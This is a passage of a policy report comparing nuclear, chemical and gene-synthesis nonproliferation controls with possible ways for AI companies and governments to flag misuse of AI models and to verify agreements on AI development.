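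The case for early consultation is even stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't add monitoring to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A reactor owner can still pay to add a camera after construction.

The commercial incentive is weaker for AI, though. A reactor buyer needs IAEA inspection to go smoothly, but few chatbot customers pick a product because its maker can report them to the authorities. Standard rules may also be hard to write. Vendors would like to build one standard product for every country, but the IAEA's system makes uniform requirements impractical, according to Third Way's *Preparing Advanced Nuclear for Global Deployment*. AI companies will have the same trouble with privacy and export laws, which differ by country.

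### What a model provider can't see

| | What it sees | What it can refuse | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment supplier | An order, a delivery address and often a stated use | The goods | A buyer who wants a particular product |
| Company that hosts a model | The user's words and some account details | An answer | Conversations that suggest a purpose |
| Open-weight developer | Nothing after the download | Nothing after the download | Nothing about individual users |

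A supplier can ask for proof of where its goods are going and treat a refusal as suspicious, but nobody expects a chatbot user to explain a question. A novelist could ask the same question as a weapons engineer, and may well ask more alarming ones. A customer's address can also mislead. A *Financial Times* investigation, as reported by Iran International, looked at British-made parts that apparently ended up in Iranian devices. It found no evidence that any Western manufacturer had knowingly exported to Iran, and couldn't establish how the parts got there.

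A supplier's refusal is also a bigger obstacle than an AI model's. If only a few firms in the world make a component, a buyer who is refused has few others to try, whereas someone who can't get an answer from one model can try another model or a library.

The AI company may see more of a buyer's letters than any supplier does. If a buyer uses a model to write to ten manufacturers, the AI company can see all ten letters, while each manufacturer sees only its own. This could make the company's reports very valuable, but preparing them means reading private business correspondence, most of which will be innocent.

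There may be nobody monitoring how an open-weight model is used. A cloud company that runs the model might have some records, but many promise not to look at customers' data. If the user runs the model on a private computer, AI and cloud companies have nothing to report, and detection depends on the manufacturers, banks and customs officers who deal with the same buyer.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American AI company's nuclear classifier flags a conversation from the business account of a trading company outside the United States. In the invented example earlier, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about one flag in 106 was correct. The reviewer should therefore start by assuming the customer is very probably harmless.

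The reviewer looks at the account's other flagged conversations and finds that the user has drafted letters to several manufacturers over six weeks. The user also asked the model to word them so that nobody would ask about the final customer. Suppose that half of all real proliferators would do this, but only one in 200 of the harmless users whom the classifier flags. The finding is then 100 times as likely to come from a proliferator. The odds were 1 to 105 before, so they are now

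(1 / 105) × 100 = 0.95

which is a probability of about 49 per cent. The calculation works only if the letters are separate evidence from whatever set off the classifier, and a real company would have to guess at both rates.

A second look has raised the probability from about 1 per cent to almost half, but roughly half of the users who get this far would still be innocent. Traders often have an ordinary reason to hide their customers' names from manufacturers, who might otherwise sell to those customers directly.

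Next, the reviewer should ask a nuclear specialist whether the goods make sense for the customer's stated business. The reviewer can describe the goods by category and leave out the user's name. If the specialist says that hospitals buy the same combination every week, the review can end without anyone outside the company learning who the user is.

If the specialist is worried, the lawyers have to decide what the company may disclose. US law generally prevents communications providers from volunteering the contents of messages to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. How these rules apply to conversations with an AI model is unsettled, and a weapons programme that is years from completion may not count as an emergency. Under European data protection law, a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime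 to a competent authority, but it should send no more than is necessary. In either case, a short summary is safer to send than the whole account history, and the company can preserve the rest until an authority demands it through the proper legal process.

Export-control law can also discourage a company from reporting a user. US rules cover technical information as well as goods, though they exempt most published information. If the company's model has already given the user controlled information, reporting the user may also mean reporting its own violation. Project Alpha's experience points to this fear of prosecution. But the company shouldn't keep serving the user as before, because knowingly helping a foreign nuclear weapons programme can be an offence.

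In this case, the company should then report to its own national authorities, meaning the export-licensing office or the police. They can stop a shipment and punish an illegal export, whereas the IAEA can investigate purchasing networks but has no authority to disrupt them. The IAEA would be interested in what the purchases reveal about a State's programme, but it normally receives such information through governments. The company can ask the licensing office to pass the report on to the IAEA, though it may never hear whether this happened. Contacting the government of the user's country would be unwise, because that government might be running the programme or might punish an innocent trader.

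A company has more reason to report directly to the IAEA if it doubts that its own government will act, for example because the suspected country is an ally. But the company may need that government's permission, which it probably won't get if most States still keep the IAEA away from their firms.

The company also has to decide whether to close the account. Its instinct will be to do so, but investigators may prefer that the account stay open. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel* explains that authorities often avoid alerting a purchasing network, partly because its members could switch to another route that takes a long time to discover. A sensible compromise is to ask the authority before closing the account and have the model refuse sensitive requests in the meantime. If the authority wants the account kept open longer, the company should get that request in writing.

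Suppose the licensing office finds the trading company's name in a manufacturer's report of an enquiry it refused two months earlier. Each report was weak, but together they may justify an investigation. The office doesn't have to tell the AI company about the manufacturer, but it should say whether the report was useful. Leybold often couldn't get reliable information about customers from the German or US government, because officials had classified much of it and neither country kept a central database. A one-word answer such as "useful" or "harmless" reveals very little, and after a few years of such answers the reviewers could tell whether they report too much.

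### Whether AI companies have such a route

AI companies already report some users. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a user to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Later that year, Anthropic announced that it had banned accounts involved in a hacking campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and had worked with the authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to tell each other about threats.

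None of these arrangements was designed for nuclear purchasing. A covert programme is rarely an imminent threat, and a police officer who receives the report may not know why the goods matter. It is unclear whether any AI company has a standing agreement with a licensing authority for this purpose. One could exist unannounced, since both sides would want to keep the details from proliferators.

The threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish don't show how many suspected nuclear cases the companies have found. The reports mainly describe hacking, fraud and propaganda, and a government could ask a company to leave out a nuclear case during an investigation. A nuclear agency that wants to know how many cases a company has found should ask it directly, and also ask how many it reported and to whom.

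Bunn and colleagues proposed in 2018 that suppliers send suspicious-transaction reports to a named government contact and receive protection from liability. They were open to either an industry standard or a legal duty. The proposal would suit AI companies too, but a legal duty could easily produce too many reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and the financial industry files millions of reports a year, partly because a bank gets into more trouble for a missing report than for an unnecessary one. If AI companies had to report suspicious nuclear conversations, many of the extra reports would be about students and engineers. A voluntary scheme that protects companies when they report in good faith seems like a better start.

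The FMF could act as the neutral third party, as Project Alpha did for British exporters. It could compare reports from several AI companies without telling any of them who the others' customers are, and might notice when a user banned by one company turned up at another. But the FMF works for its members, who are competitors, so a university or a nonproliferation institute might find it easier to win the trust of users and governments. Whichever organization takes this role would need legal advice on privacy before receiving any customer names.

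A company that doesn't want to wait for any of this can begin with an exercise. In the United States, the FBI has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office, and the Commerce Department takes tips about illegal exports. The company could send both of them an invented case, clearly marked as a test, and see who replies, how long it takes and what else they ask for.

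## How the chemical and gene-synthesis industries came to accept controls

Nuclear suppliers could mostly decide for themselves whether to report a suspicious customer. Chemical companies accepted much more demanding controls, under which international inspectors visit their ordinary factories. Governments tried to agree on a similar system for biology but gave up in 2001, partly because drug companies objected. In 2009, five of the largest companies that make DNA to order agreed to check their orders and customers, though no law required it.

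### The chemical industry joins the negotiations

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, earlier arms-control treaties had seldom affected private companies directly. This one had to, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines.

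In the 1960s the US chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. But on 12 October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of US chemicals, endorsed the planned ban on chemical weapons. Bernauer's UN guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), calls this a hard choice because companies would have extra work and might lose trade secrets. The association asked the US government to protect confidential information. It also opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants and said that no routine system could be foolproof.

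The timing helps explain the decision. The United States proposed intrusive inspections in 1984, but the Soviet Union rejected them. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, and the US association announced its support two months later. Bernauer attributes the industry's late interest to a treaty suddenly being within reach. Companies had little reason to spend time on the draft until it seemed likely to become law, which gave them a strong reason to influence it.

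Industry associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Europe and Japan then met the negotiators in Geneva, including for five days in June 1989. Companies also worked with their governments on trial inspections to test the draft procedures in real plants. Such trials can show, for example, whether an inspector can check a production line without seeing the recipe, a question diplomats would otherwise argue about for months.

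### The Canberra conference

The largest meeting took place in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Australia and the United States had first proposed a conference on controlling trade in chemicals and equipment that could be used for weapons. Many developing countries saw export controls as a way for rich countries to keep technology from them, and some might have stayed away, so the hosts changed the subject to support for a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Bernauer counts 66 states at the conference, while the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* mentions 70 governments.

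Industry representatives jointly promised to work with governments towards a ban. The Los Angeles Times reported that they spoke for 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers, and quoted an Australian delegate as saying that the global industry had never made a joint statement on anything. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections. In their statement, the representatives also asked for a treaty that protected the free exchange of chemicals and technology, which suited both the companies and the developing countries.

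Several national associations also announced their own controls. The US association planned a voluntary programme in which its 175 member firms would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive exports and report suspicious orders to the government. These controls could begin before the treaty came into force, which took another eight years.

The Indian defence institute IDSA (2012) considers the support of industry and civil society critical to many countries' decisions to ratify. This is plausible, because a parliament could much more easily reject a treaty that its country's largest manufacturers opposed.

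### Why companies supported inspection

The companies wanted better terms for inspections that were likely to happen anyway, so it made sense for them to help write the rules on how long inspectors could stay, what they could see and who could read their reports. The associations offered advice on these points.

Chemical companies also had a reputation to repair. The US industry had suffered from its part in making Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and from other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. Helping to ban poison gas was a good way to show that they weren't in the weapons business.

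Trade became another reason to support the Convention. It required members to stop trading in some of the listed chemicals with States that hadn't joined, starting three years after it took effect. American companies could therefore lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out, and the US association made this argument before the Senate approved the Convention in April 1997.

It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. Reputation had been a problem for years before 1987, so it can't fully explain the timing. The trade rule can't explain a decision made ten years before the Senate vote. The prospect of an actual treaty fits the dates best, and the other motives probably made the decision easier for executives to defend to shareholders.

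### Which chemicals and how much

The negotiators limited the burden by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how dangerous each chemical is and how much peaceful use it has, and by setting thresholds for each schedule. A plant has to declare its activities above one threshold and may receive routine inspections above a second, which is usually higher.

| Type of chemical | Peaceful use | A plant declares above | Routine inspection above |
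|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Very little, mainly research and medicine | 100 g a year | The same amount |
| Schedule 2 | Some, usually in modest quantities | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industrial use | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Very wide | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

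Governments apply the strictest rules to Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and only for permitted purposes. The last row covers plants that make unlisted chemicals but might be able to switch to making weapons.

Inspectors therefore never visit small laboratories or ordinary shops. This helped win support, since most chemical businesses had nothing to fear from the rules. But somebody could make a dangerous amount while staying below a threshold, so governments also need police work and export controls.

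Inspections are infrequent for most plants. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government supported restoring the number of industry inspections to 241 a year. At that rate, an average site would receive a visit about once in 20 years. The OPCW visits the more sensitive plants more often, so a large producer of harmless chemicals may wait even longer.

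### Managed access at a chemical plant

Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, in addition to the routine ones. Inspectors can go to any site in the suspected State, declared or not. This worried companies as well as defence ministries, because a rival government might make an accusation to see inside a factory.

Britain had suggested a solution during the negotiations. The inspected State could offer something other than full access, such as samples from around a building. The final treaty gives inspectors more rights than this, but it keeps the idea of limited access in return for other evidence. Under managed access, the State and the inspectors negotiate the details at the site, and the State may:

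- remove confidential papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present
- ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random
- admit only some of the inspectors to a particular area, in exceptional cases.

A State that withholds something under these limits must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) describes similar rules for the visits that negotiators later discussed for biology. A State could take whatever measures it thought necessary to protect confidentiality, and inspectors had to respect them, but the State still had to offer the inspectors an alternative.

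Suppose a company is making a new pesticide by a secret process, and inspectors want to know whether one reactor has made nerve agent. The company covers the control panel because the temperatures would reveal its method. The inspectors instead take a sample from the pipework and run it through an instrument whose software compares the result with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. If there are none, the inspectors have their answer without learning how the pesticide is made.

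The limit on buildings has a cost that both sides can estimate. If a site has 40 buildings, two of which contain evidence of a violation, and inspectors choose 10 at random, their chance of finding at least one of the two is

1 − (30/40) × (29/39) = 0.44

or 44 per cent. If they may choose 20, the chance rises to 76 per cent. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better than this, and a State that moved the evidence beforehand would make their chances worse.

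Managed access also depends on inspectors keeping secrets after they leave the site. The Convention has an annex on confidentiality, the OPCW can discipline staff who break the rules, and a commission settles disputes between member states over leaks. A company can't be certain that nothing will leak, but it knows the rules in advance and can complain, normally through its government, if something does.

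No member requested a challenge inspection during at least the treaty's first 25 years. Practice exercises have tested the procedure, but nobody knows how it would work against a determined government in a real dispute. The evidence for routine industrial inspections is much better, because the OPCW has carried out thousands of them.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. By 2001, according to NTI, the chairman's draft had four main elements: states would declare the facilities most easily diverted to weapons, answer questions about those declarations, accept random visits to check them, and accept investigations of alleged violations.

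The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001, three days into a session meant to be decisive. The Acronym Institute, which followed arms-control talks, reported that the United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate such an agreement, and few other countries wanted to continue without it. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the US delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Delegates adjourned the conference for almost a year to avoid a complete breakdown.

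Drug companies had lobbied throughout. IDSA's *The BWC and Industry* lists a statement of principles from the US drug makers' association in May 1996 and papers from European associations in 1998. In July 2001, the month of the US rejection, American, European and Japanese industry groups issued a joint position. The companies feared that inspectors would take away secrets worth billions of dollars. A chemical company can refuse to show its recipe, but a biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a microbe strain that a competitor could grow from a tiny sample.

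The US government cited the burden on its biotechnology and drug companies as one reason for opposing the protocol, but it also argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons", in a statement reprinted by Dando and Whitby (2024). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that the US was unwilling to open some of its own programmes to international scrutiny.

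The doubts about verification had some technical basis. An article from the Arms Control Association describes mock inspections of legal biological plants that left inspectors less confident that the plants were obeying the treaty. Vaccine factories use much the same equipment as a weapons programme would. Negotiators also couldn't copy the chemical thresholds, because microbes multiply and a small stock can become a large one within days. However, the article argues against routine visits, and some other governments drew more hopeful conclusions from their own trials.

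Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the US rejection, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Nobody can test this claim, but the text still had opponents besides the United States.

The drug companies' objections explain only part of the failure. European companies signed the same joint paper as the American ones, yet most European governments still wanted a protocol. The US government already tended to agree with the companies. Their support might have made rejecting the protocol more embarrassing, but it wouldn't have solved the problem of telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

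Drug makers also had less to gain than the chemical companies did, which helps explain the scepticism NTI reports from private industry groups. They already dealt with strict health regulators, had no scandal comparable to Agent Orange to live down, and would have taken on a new set of inspections for very little in return.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, later brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections in detail, and held up the chemical industry as the example to follow. These experts could not commit their employers, but their work suggests that at least some of the opposition was to this particular protocol rather than to all inspections. Trials planned by industry would have been more useful before 2001, when the protocol's text could still be improved.

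### How DNA companies began to screen orders

A gene-synthesis company makes DNA to order. The customer sends a sequence as a string of letters and receives the physical DNA by post. Researchers use this service for work such as developing vaccines, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus.

In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a flat in London. The order drew considerable attention to screening, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, an American engineering-biology group. A short segment is far from a working virus, but the order showed that a supplier might not ask who was buying.

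Companies had already begun to organise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes an early industry group that in October 2007 helped set up a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI. The group depended on volunteers and gradually stopped working. Five German companies formed another association in 2007. Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and planned to share the cost of a screening system.

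In November 2009 five major suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and published a common screening protocol. They had consulted the FBI and other US agencies for more than three years, according to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium's members had about 80 per cent of the market in the 2010s, so a small group could screen most orders fairly early on. By 2022 it had 23 members.

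A typical order goes through several checks:

1. Software compares the whole sequence with databases. Bionity, a trade news site that carried the announcement, mentions the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one of the large international sequence databases.
2. If there is a match, a biologist decides whether it matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so a match often means nothing.
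3. Staff check the customer's identity, institution and delivery address, and compare the name with government lists of people and organisations they may not supply.
4. For a sequence of concern, they ask what the customer wants it for and whether the institution can confirm this.
5. The company then ships the order, refuses it or contacts the authorities, and keeps a record for later.

The software check resembles a classifier for AI conversations, with a human reviewer to handle false alarms. But the DNA company, like a supplier of nuclear equipment, knows what the customer wants and can ask for proof before shipping anything.

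AI-designed sequences have since exposed weaknesses in the screening software, which DNA companies and the makers of screening tools then repaired together.

### Why some companies may not screen

Most of the cost of screening comes from paying experts to review the orders that software flags. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, and its software flags 5 per cent of them. An expert paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order. The reviews cost $250,000 a year, or $2.50 per order. If the company would otherwise make a profit of $5 per order, the reviews take half of it. A competitor that skips them can charge less and deliver sooner.

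Screening by one company also does less good if a refused customer can go to another. If q is the chance that the customer gets the same DNA elsewhere, a refusal prevents only a share

1 − q

of the harm. When q is 0.9, nine out of ten refusals achieve nothing except a lost sale. If nearly every supplier screens, q falls and each company's effort is worth more. A voluntary group therefore has trouble with the last few suppliers, who have the most to gain from staying outside.

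The consortium's own controls also have a gap. According to EBRC, when a company joins, it has to show that it can screen orders, but nobody has to test it again. A member could let its system go out of date and still use the consortium's name. Regular tests with harmless imitation orders would fix most of this at little cost.

*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by AEI, a Washington think tank that usually favours free markets, argues that a legal requirement to screen would help responsible companies. Those that meet US standards would keep access to the world's largest market, and the others would lose it. This would remove the price advantage of not screening, at least for sales to American customers. It would have much less effect on foreign suppliers selling to foreign buyers.

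### The rules in 2026

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. No law required suppliers to screen, so the government then used its research funding to encourage them. The White House science office released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers that refused would lose many of their best customers.

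In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August. The health department's official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, states that an update will follow when the new version is available. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, couldn't determine in July 2026 whether the science office had finished the work, according to Legis1 (2026), but another Legis1 summary of the Service's research states that the framework had not been replaced. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the future of the rules uncertain.

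This uncertainty discourages companies from investing. A supplier that bought better software to keep its federally funded customers can't be sure the government will still reward it. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, warns about "policy whiplash between administrations" and recommends that Congress put the requirement into law.

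In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). That June, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Unlike the funding rule, such a law would also cover privately funded purchases.

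The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would require screening, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. Most countries have no specific rule, so screening still depends largely on the consortium's standard.

### The chemical weapons organisation and AI

The OPCW has done more on AI than its small public profile suggests. In April 2024 it held a two-day meeting with ten outside experts. According to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations, the participants included IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture. In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 people from governments, industry, universities and other organisations. One theme was that developing countries should also benefit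 from AI (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW has also supported four research projects on using AI in its own work.

An OPCW temporary working group of 15 experts began a one-year study in January 2025. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a member from Google DeepMind and another from Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical reactions. Speakers came from Google DeepMind, IBM and Nvidia. An IAEA official spoke at the third meeting, held from 16 to 18 September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

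OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the members or invited speakers of the group that wrote the recommendations. They may have been at the Rabat conference, but the group evidently had little direct contact with these two companies, whose chatbots are among the most used. The group did use one of Anthropic's Claude models to help draft its report.

The choice of participants reflects the group's main interests, which were highly automated laboratories and specialised software that predicts the properties of chemicals or plans how to make them. The specialised software can help a chemist find a safer medicine, but it could also reduce the expertise needed to make a toxic chemical. General chatbots were a smaller part of the study.

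Two of the 16 recommendations would bring the OPCW closer to AI companies. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of suppliers of AI tools for chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and to warn these suppliers about the risks. It also wants a list of signs of misuse, which experts from member States could draw up in workshops. The group's public examples include unusual patterns of questions and the purchase of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The NNSA gave Anthropic a similar list for nuclear conversations but kept it private.

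For the OPCW's own work, the group also suggests software to read the declarations that States submit, with an expert checking every record, and a secure chatbot cut off from outside networks. Outside experts told the IAEA to look for similar tools. The two agencies could share some of their tests of such tools, as long as neither had to share its confidential data.

These are all recommendations to the OPCW's head, not decisions by its members. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, was due to take over that job in July 2026, and she also has to deal with a shortage of inspections. The most useful low-cost step would be to invite the staff who test chemical risks at OpenAI and Anthropic to the proposed workshops. Both companies have advertised for such specialists, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering*. The article is an opinion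 piece, but the history of DNA screening gives some support to its argument that in-house safety work won't survive competition without outside oversight.

### What carries over to AI

| | Chemicals | Biology | Gene synthesis | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Listed chemicals above set amounts, and plants that could make them | Nothing, because the protocol failed; it would have covered the most relevant facilities | Orders for dangerous sequences, and who places them | What a model will answer, and in some cases who uses it |
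| Number of firms | Thousands of plants; 175 firms made about 90% of US chemicals in 1989 | Many drug and biotechnology firms, plus public laboratories | Five founders in 2009 and 23 consortium members in 2022, plus outsiders | A few frontier developers, and many that publish or adapt open-weight models |
| Who sees misuse | Inspectors, customs officers and suppliers | Mainly intelligence agencies and insiders | The company, before it ships | The company that hosts the model; nobody may see it with an open-weight model |
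| What industry gained | A say in the rules, protection of secrets, secure trade and a better reputation | Very little on offer | A common standard, a better reputation and access to some customers | Mostly reputation so far |
| Who enforces | Governments; the OPCW inspects and reports | Nobody | The companies; US funding agencies in part, under rules now in doubt | Mostly the companies, with a few laws on disclosure |

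The chemical industry's experience suggests that AI companies will put serious effort into shared rules once they believe rules are coming. An agency can use that moment well only if it already knows which engineers to invite and what to ask them. It should also have something to offer the companies, perhaps a single set of tests that several governments accept, so that they don't have to repeat similar work in each country.

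Trials should come before the text of an agreement is final. Chemical companies and governments tested procedures in working plants while they could still change the draft. The detailed industry plans for biological inspections, however, came after the talks collapsed. An AI company and a nuclear agency could likewise try out a reporting form or a safety test for a few months before signing a long agreement.

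In the pesticide example, an instrument that reports only whether a listed chemical is present lets inspectors learn that fact without learning a company's secrets. The NNSA similarly told Anthropic whether a label was right but not why. Proposed inspections of AI itself would need equally selective tools, which are harder to build for software than for chemicals.

DNA companies' experience is probably the closest to what AI companies face now, because in both industries a few firms receive requests from strangers and have to judge which are dangerous. AI companies could fairly easily avoid two of the consortium's weaknesses. They could test each other's model safeguards at every major model release, instead of once on joining a group, and pay staff to run the group so that it doesn't fade away like the early volunteer network.

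Governments could also copy the American funding rule by buying AI services only from companies with tested model safeguards. A new president can quickly undo such a rule, as the events of 2025 showed, so a law would be safer. A purchasing rule also wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government.

The chemical thresholds don't transfer well to AI. A quantity of a listed chemical can be measured the same way in any country, but no agreed number of nuclear questions separates a student from a proliferator. Computing power is easier to count, but it measures how a company built a model, not what a customer does with it. The failed biological protocol is a better guide. If experts can't tell lawful from unlawful activity by looking at it, more access may only confuse them further.

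A refusal also has less effect in AI, because a refused chatbot user may need only an open-weight model, while a refused DNA customer still has to find another company or a machine to make the DNA. If the open-weight model is good enough for the task, q is close to 1, and governments would do better to protect the material and equipment that a proliferator still needs.

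## Using inspectors' experience to design checks on AI

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need checks as selective as those at chemical plants. Most of these checks would take place in data centres, which house the chips companies use to train and run their models. Former IAEA inspectors and other nonproliferation specialists could help design them, because they know how States hide things and how to ask about a discrepancy without starting a diplomatic dispute.

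### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

AI executives have mostly talked about something bigger, an international agency like the IAEA. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", with powers to inspect systems and require audits. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). By June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had cited the IAEA as a guiding example in an interview, which Horowitz and Kahn discuss in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

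According to Digi24, Altman and the director of the CIA still often cited the IAEA in 2026. But AI executives' detailed plans now follow other models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that in July Hassabis proposed a body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation.

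Neither model involves governments checking on each other. At the UN Security Council in September, the United States also opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). For now, AI policy is more likely to borrow the IAEA's methods than its structure.

### Twenty-four tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec, a consultant who once worked at the IAEA, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate States. For each counterpart, she asks how hard it would be to build, whether many countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

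The IAEA gets its information from what the State reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news and scientific papers. Analysts compare all three, so they may catch a false declaration by checking it against the other two. Krawec recommends using overlapping sources of information to check AI as well.

She discusses three of the tools at length. Papers by other researchers, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rate some of the physical tools.

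| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports beyond a State's legal duties | Companies publish more about computing use, audits and red-teaming | Medium (Krawec) |
| Itemised list of a plant's nuclear material | Confidential list of a data centre's hardware | Low at present (Krawec) |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras trained on the chips, and joint monitoring of entrances | Entrance monitoring highly feasible within two years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
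| Inspections | Visits to data centres, chip factories and stores | Usable now, but labour-intensive (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
| Environmental sampling | Nothing close; heat and electricity use come nearest | Poor, because heat doesn't show what the computers are doing |
| Open-source analysis | A public database of AI developments | High (Krawec) |

### Declarations and hardware lists

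Under the IAEA's voluntary scheme, States can report things their agreements don't require, such as some exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards. Krawec would add incidents, known misuse, outside audits and specific red-teaming results. She thinks companies might publish more under the threat of legislation.

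The main weakness of system cards is that nobody can check them against an inspection's findings. So when a section is missing, as the nuclear one is from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, outsiders can't tell what its absence means.

The compulsory list is more demanding. A nuclear plant has to count and measure all its material and record its type, amount, form and location. Krawec's version for a data centre would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and the operator would submit it confidentially.

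Her rating is low because there is no international body that could demand such a list, but she calls the idea conceptually sound. Even without a treaty, a national government could require a list from data centres on its territory. This would also be a useful first step towards a treaty, since the IAEA relies on national authorities to collect operators' records.

### Cameras, seals and visits

Data centres already have fences and cameras, so inspectors could watch what goes in and out if the operator gave them access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes this idea from START, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, under which inspectors watched the gates of certain missile factories. Inside the building, inspectors would probably install their own cameras to watch the chips.

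Cameras would help keep the count of chips accurate, but they would not protect the models, because a model can be sent out through a cable, while a missile has to leave through a gate. Governments could also monitor network traffic jointly, but companies would worry much more about that because their customers' data travels through the same cables.

A seal on a server would show whether anyone had opened it. But technicians routinely open servers to replace parts, so seals would suit chips in storage better than chips in use.

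A government could send inspectors to count chips now, without new technology, but they might not catch a company that was working hard to deceive them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for auditing AI, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers consider that level not yet feasible.

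Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing. If inspectors look for about 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. To detect a loss of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, they would need to look for about 3,000. These figures come from the rule of three, which also applies to tests of a classifier.

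They would also need a procedure for what happens next. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA starts by asking the State a question and can end by requesting more access than usual.

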